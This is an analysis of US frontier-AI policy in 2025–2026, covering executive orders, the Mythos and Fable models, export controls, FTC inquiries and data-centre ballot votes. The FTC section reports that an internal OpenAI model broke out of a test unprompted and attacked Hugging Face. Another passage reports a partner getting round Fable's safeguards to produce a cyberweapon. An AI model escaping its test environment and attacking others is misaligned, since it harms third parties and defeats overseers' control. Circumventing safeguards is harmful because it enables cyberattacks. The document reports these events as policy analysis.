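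Developers' own safety classifications became more worrying in 2025. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any earlier model because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic training make a biological or chemical weapon. The House passed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws the same day. On 17 July, OpenAI put its ChatGPT agent in its "high" category for biological risk, and the White House published the Action Plan six days later.

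Both companies made these classifications as a precaution and said they lacked definite proof of the danger. A developer may also have commercial reasons to advertise how capable its models are. But the extra safeguards cost money and sometimes block legitimate users, so the companies had some reason not to adopt them for show.

The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, noted that several developers had added safeguards for the same reason. According to the Center for American Progress's summary, the report grouped the risks into misuse, malfunctions such as loss of control, and effects on society such as mass job losses. Fears about elections had eased since 2023, but the evidence on weapons and hacking was more worrying at the end of 2025 than at the start.

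### What reasons did officials give?

None of the main federal texts justifies loosening the rules on the grounds that AI looks safer. If that had been the reason, officials would probably have said so, since it would have been popular. Trump's order of 23 January 2025 justifies the review of Biden's policies by the need for American dominance and for AI free of ideological bias. His December 2025 order against state AI laws cites the burden of fifty different sets of rules, competition with other countries and, again, ideological bias. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

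The White House warned in its Action Plan that the most powerful systems might pose "novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The plan told agencies to test frontier models for these dangers, and to require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. It also discouraged states from regulating AI. Goldman (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, concluded that safety was among the things the plan left behind. That fairly describes the plan's priorities, but the White House clearly knew about the risks.

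The European Commission, which blamed late technical standards for its delay, did not claim that AI had become safer either.

Official texts are imperfect evidence of motives, because politicians choose reasons that sound good. An order in June 2026 brought back some federal oversight, but the official language had hardly changed since 2025. The order's text in the Federal Register still opens by praising innovation and rejecting "overly burdensome regulation".

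### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it only to selected partners, such as technology companies and banks, so they could fix their systems first. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them.

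Senior officials reacted quickly to Anthropic's Mythos model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks about it, according to Fortune (2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the White House also temporarily stopped Anthropic from giving the model to more companies.

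Officials did not have to rely on Anthropic's word alone about the danger, which sceptics could suspect the company of exaggerating because it wanted regulation. Kahn notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body.

An order was ready by 21 May, and Trump had invited company executives to watch him sign it. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg then spoke to Trump, who called off the signing hours before the ceremony. Sacks feared that voluntary testing would work as a licensing system and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

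The industry was divided, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both supported the order. According to Semafor, Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies develop competing models, succeeded partly because they found allies among White House economic advisers and Vance's staff. A source told Axios (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026) that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation", which would mean the callers were telling him what he already wanted to hear.

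The victory lasted 12 days, until Trump signed the order on 2 June. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes how Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the proposal despite Sacks's resistance. Executives at several of the largest AI companies also told the administration that it could not put off a decision forever, because their models were becoming more powerful. Officials cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30 and made few other substantive changes.

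Under the order, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of how well a model can hack. Developers can then choose to show a covered model to the government up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The order would not cover a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking, although developers had been warning about biological risks for a year.

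The order does not require anyone to share a model, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) points out. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies possible gaps: a major developer might refuse to take part, the definition might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the dangers.

### The action against Anthropic's models

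On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model in the same class as Mythos, with safeguards against misuse. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

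Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The legal basis was probably a rule that treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department can apply the rule to a single company by letter, without notice or public comment. But it is very unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

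Sacks said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. An interviewer for Tech Policy Press said independent researchers who studied Amazon's findings had concluded that the findings fell short of working attack code. CEPA, a think tank, notes that American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

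Some observers thought the real cause was Anthropic's ongoing dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials were probably not very frightened by Fable and wanted to punish the company. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the action, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

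The feud with Anthropic is a weaker explanation for what the government did next. On 26 June OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the administration, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it could not release the model to the public until the administration agreed in July. Officials were therefore worried about more than one company, although they gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request. The feud probably explains why the government treated Anthropic so harshly, and fear of hacking explains why it wanted control over releases.

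Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk.

Conner (2026) described the result as a licensing system in practice in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. The order says it authorises no compulsory licensing. But a developer that had watched Anthropic lose its best models would have been unwise to refuse a "voluntary" review. Conner had made the same argument in August for the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The complaint isn't only partisan, since *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar conclusion in June.

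### The FTC inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, had started to act before Mythos. In September 2025 it demanded information from seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, about how chatbots affect children and teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). The White House was arguing for lighter regulation at the time, so officials were treating harm to children differently from the risks of frontier models.

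The FTC began a broader inquiry in the summer of 2026. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC had demanded documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later in October that it also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies. By then the companies had disclosed new kinds of incident. Leicht describes in *Locked Down* how an internal OpenAI model broke out of a test without being told to and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

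The FTC was using its existing power over unfair and deceptive business practices. That power allows it to punish a company that misleads customers about safety, but not to license models or require tests before release. The inquiries may never lead to penalties, but record lobbying did not prevent them.

### Public opinion and the data-centre votes

Voters were angriest about data centres. Arria (2026), in *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser*, cites a Gallup poll from May 2026 in which seven in ten Americans opposed building a data centre in their area. In a December 2025 poll by Blue Rose Research, people said they would rather live near a prison or a nuclear power plant than near one. More than 500 local governments had banned or paused data centres before the midterms.

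In November voters approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centres. *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026), an early Axios report, gives only about two dozen, because officials were still counting. Arria says that data-centre questions appeared on the ballot in 13 states, while CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), found the 41 restrictions in 10. Both could be right if some states voted only on other kinds of data-centre question.

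The margins were often large. In Edgewater, Florida, 77 per cent voted for restrictions, and several Ohio towns passed theirs with more than 70 per cent (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). But campaigners put measures on the ballot where opposition is already strong, so Gallup's figure is a better guide to national opinion than the 41 votes.

The votes are also weak evidence of what people think about frontier regulation. People objected mainly to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and tax breaks. A voter can oppose a data centre next door without having a view on whether the government should test models for hacking. Curi reports that Californians appeared to be rejecting a tax on billionaires that technology leaders had campaigned against, so hostility to the industry did not lead voters to support every measure it opposed.

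Voters also favoured regulation in polls that asked directly about frontier models. In a May 2026 survey of Republican voters, 79 per cent wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87 per cent wanted it to be able to block any that threatened national security. These figures probably overstate how strongly voters felt, because the survey was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, and few people would oppose blocking something described as a threat to national security. Still, they are not evidence that Republican voters wanted the rules loosened.

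States did more than Congress to meet this demand. The counts in the table come from Brennen (2026), *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*.

| | By 1 July 2025 | By 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws enacted | 121 | 109 |
| Data-centre laws enacted | 27 | 28 |
| States that enacted an AI law | 39 | 29 |

Trump's December 2025 order may have discouraged some states from passing AI laws, since ten fewer had passed one by July. If the threat to broadband money was the reason, states with more money at stake should have been less likely to pass one. States without a new AI law did have more broadband funding, an average of $921 million against $742 million for the others, but that group included California, whose share is so large that Brennen expected the pattern to reverse once it passed a law.

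The order may have affected the subjects of state laws more than their number. It exempted child safety and data centres from preemption, and states were active on both in 2026. Fourteen states, eight of them under full Republican control, passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products, while only Illinois was close to adding a new frontier AI law. But voters also care most about child safety and data centres, so states might have chosen those subjects without the order.

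### What drove the turn?

Evidence about the models' capabilities best explains the timing of the federal response. The Commerce Department already tested some models under voluntary agreements, but the administration planned a general scheme for early access only after Anthropic announced Mythos, and it had an order ready within weeks. The order deals almost entirely with hacking, which also suggests that it was a response to that evidence.

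Public anger does not explain the order's contents well. An order meant to calm voters would have addressed jobs, electricity bills or children, but this one addressed none of them. The ballot measures came five months later, so they cannot have caused the order. Polls did make it politically easier to sign, however. In the week Trump postponed it, more than 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, published a letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. Officials who wanted to act could tell the president that part of his own base agreed with them.

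Security and finance officials turned the evidence into a policy. Leicht argues that small banks' fears of cyberattacks got Bessent involved, and that officials worried about security now matter more than the technology investors who dominate the public argument. If Leicht is right about the banks, the government took up the risk partly because another industry complained. Banks are rich and well organised, and they could see exactly how Mythos might hurt them. The possible victims of an engineered pandemic are not organised in this way, which may be one reason the biological warnings of 2025 had so little effect.

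Agencies also had their own reasons to get involved. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies fought over who would test the models, according to a Washington Post report that Kahn cites, and the winner would gain staff and influence. Such rivalry can affect who runs a policy without causing it. The government's assessments are classified, so it is hard for outsiders to know how much officials learned from their own tests and how much from the companies.

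AI super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by mid-July, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), and federal lobbying was at record levels. Even so, the administration took more control over frontier models than Biden had.

### Could voluntary, secret oversight suit the industry?

One objection is that the June order was not a defeat for the industry, because large developers prefer private arrangements with officials to public law. They had some reason to like this one, because the leading companies already let a Commerce Department centre test their models voluntarily. The order also protects their trade secrets, sets no penalties, and lets them help choose which partners get early access. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress, so its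 promise not to create one gave up very little.

The administration finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, which could also help the companies. Outsiders can't tell which abilities bring a model under review or what evidence the NSA needs, and another article in Tech Policy Press lists both among the questions the government should answer. A company with good White House contacts can find out more than a small competitor can, and journalists can't check whether officials followed their own rules.

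The companies' reactions suggest they disliked the system in practice. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government access to become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy. Sam Altman described the limited launch of GPT-5.6 as "bad news". Anthropic lost its two best models for more than two weeks. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory testing by outside experts two days before the Commerce Department's letter, and had also asked for protection against political favouritism. The R Street Institute, which usually opposes AI regulation, also criticised the action.

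The written order probably suits large developers better than a strict law would. But officials can change an unwritten system at any time, and no company can be sure that it will stay in favour. That uncertainty makes access to the president more valuable, because a company can challenge a published rule in court but may have to contact the White House about a secret one. This kind of oversight may therefore increase the industry's spending on influence, even if it also makes the models safer.

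### What this implies for forecasts

Federal AI policy became looser in 2025, when developers reported growing biological risks, and federal control over frontier models became tighter in 2026, when lobbying reached a record. Some forecasts assume that governments will regulate once the danger looks serious, and these would have been partly wrong, as would those that assume the industry is rich enough to prevent regulation.

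Forecasts would be more accurate if they treated money and access as affecting when governments respond and what form the response takes. Three phone calls and a former adviser's campaign delayed the June order by 12 days and helped shorten the review period by two-thirds, but they did not stop the order. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who had defied the White House, still abandoned a broad bill on AI and child safety under pressure from the administration and the industry, according to PYMNTS. After beating an incumbent whom Leading the Future supported, he planned to bring the bill back.

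How quickly governments respond also depends on the kind of evidence. Mythos found flaws that engineers could check, in software that powerful organisations relied on. A warning that a model might help someone make a biological weapon is harder to test safely and easier for officials to put off. Forecasters should therefore expect a faster response to dangers that experts can demonstrate than to dangers that may be worse but are harder to prove.

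This is one episode under an unusual president, and the feud with Anthropic makes it harder to interpret, but it shows that a government can act before a disaster. The response might have been weaker if Anthropic had released Mythos without a warning, or if a company that opposed regulation had been the first to build a model with the same abilities.

A delay can also do lasting harm even if no rule is cancelled. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the government had voluntary agreements with some companies but no general scheme for seeing frontier models before release. Suppose a dangerous ability spreads from one developer to freely downloadable models within a year. A rule that takes effect after six months can still limit who gets that ability, but the same rule after 16 months cannot, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.
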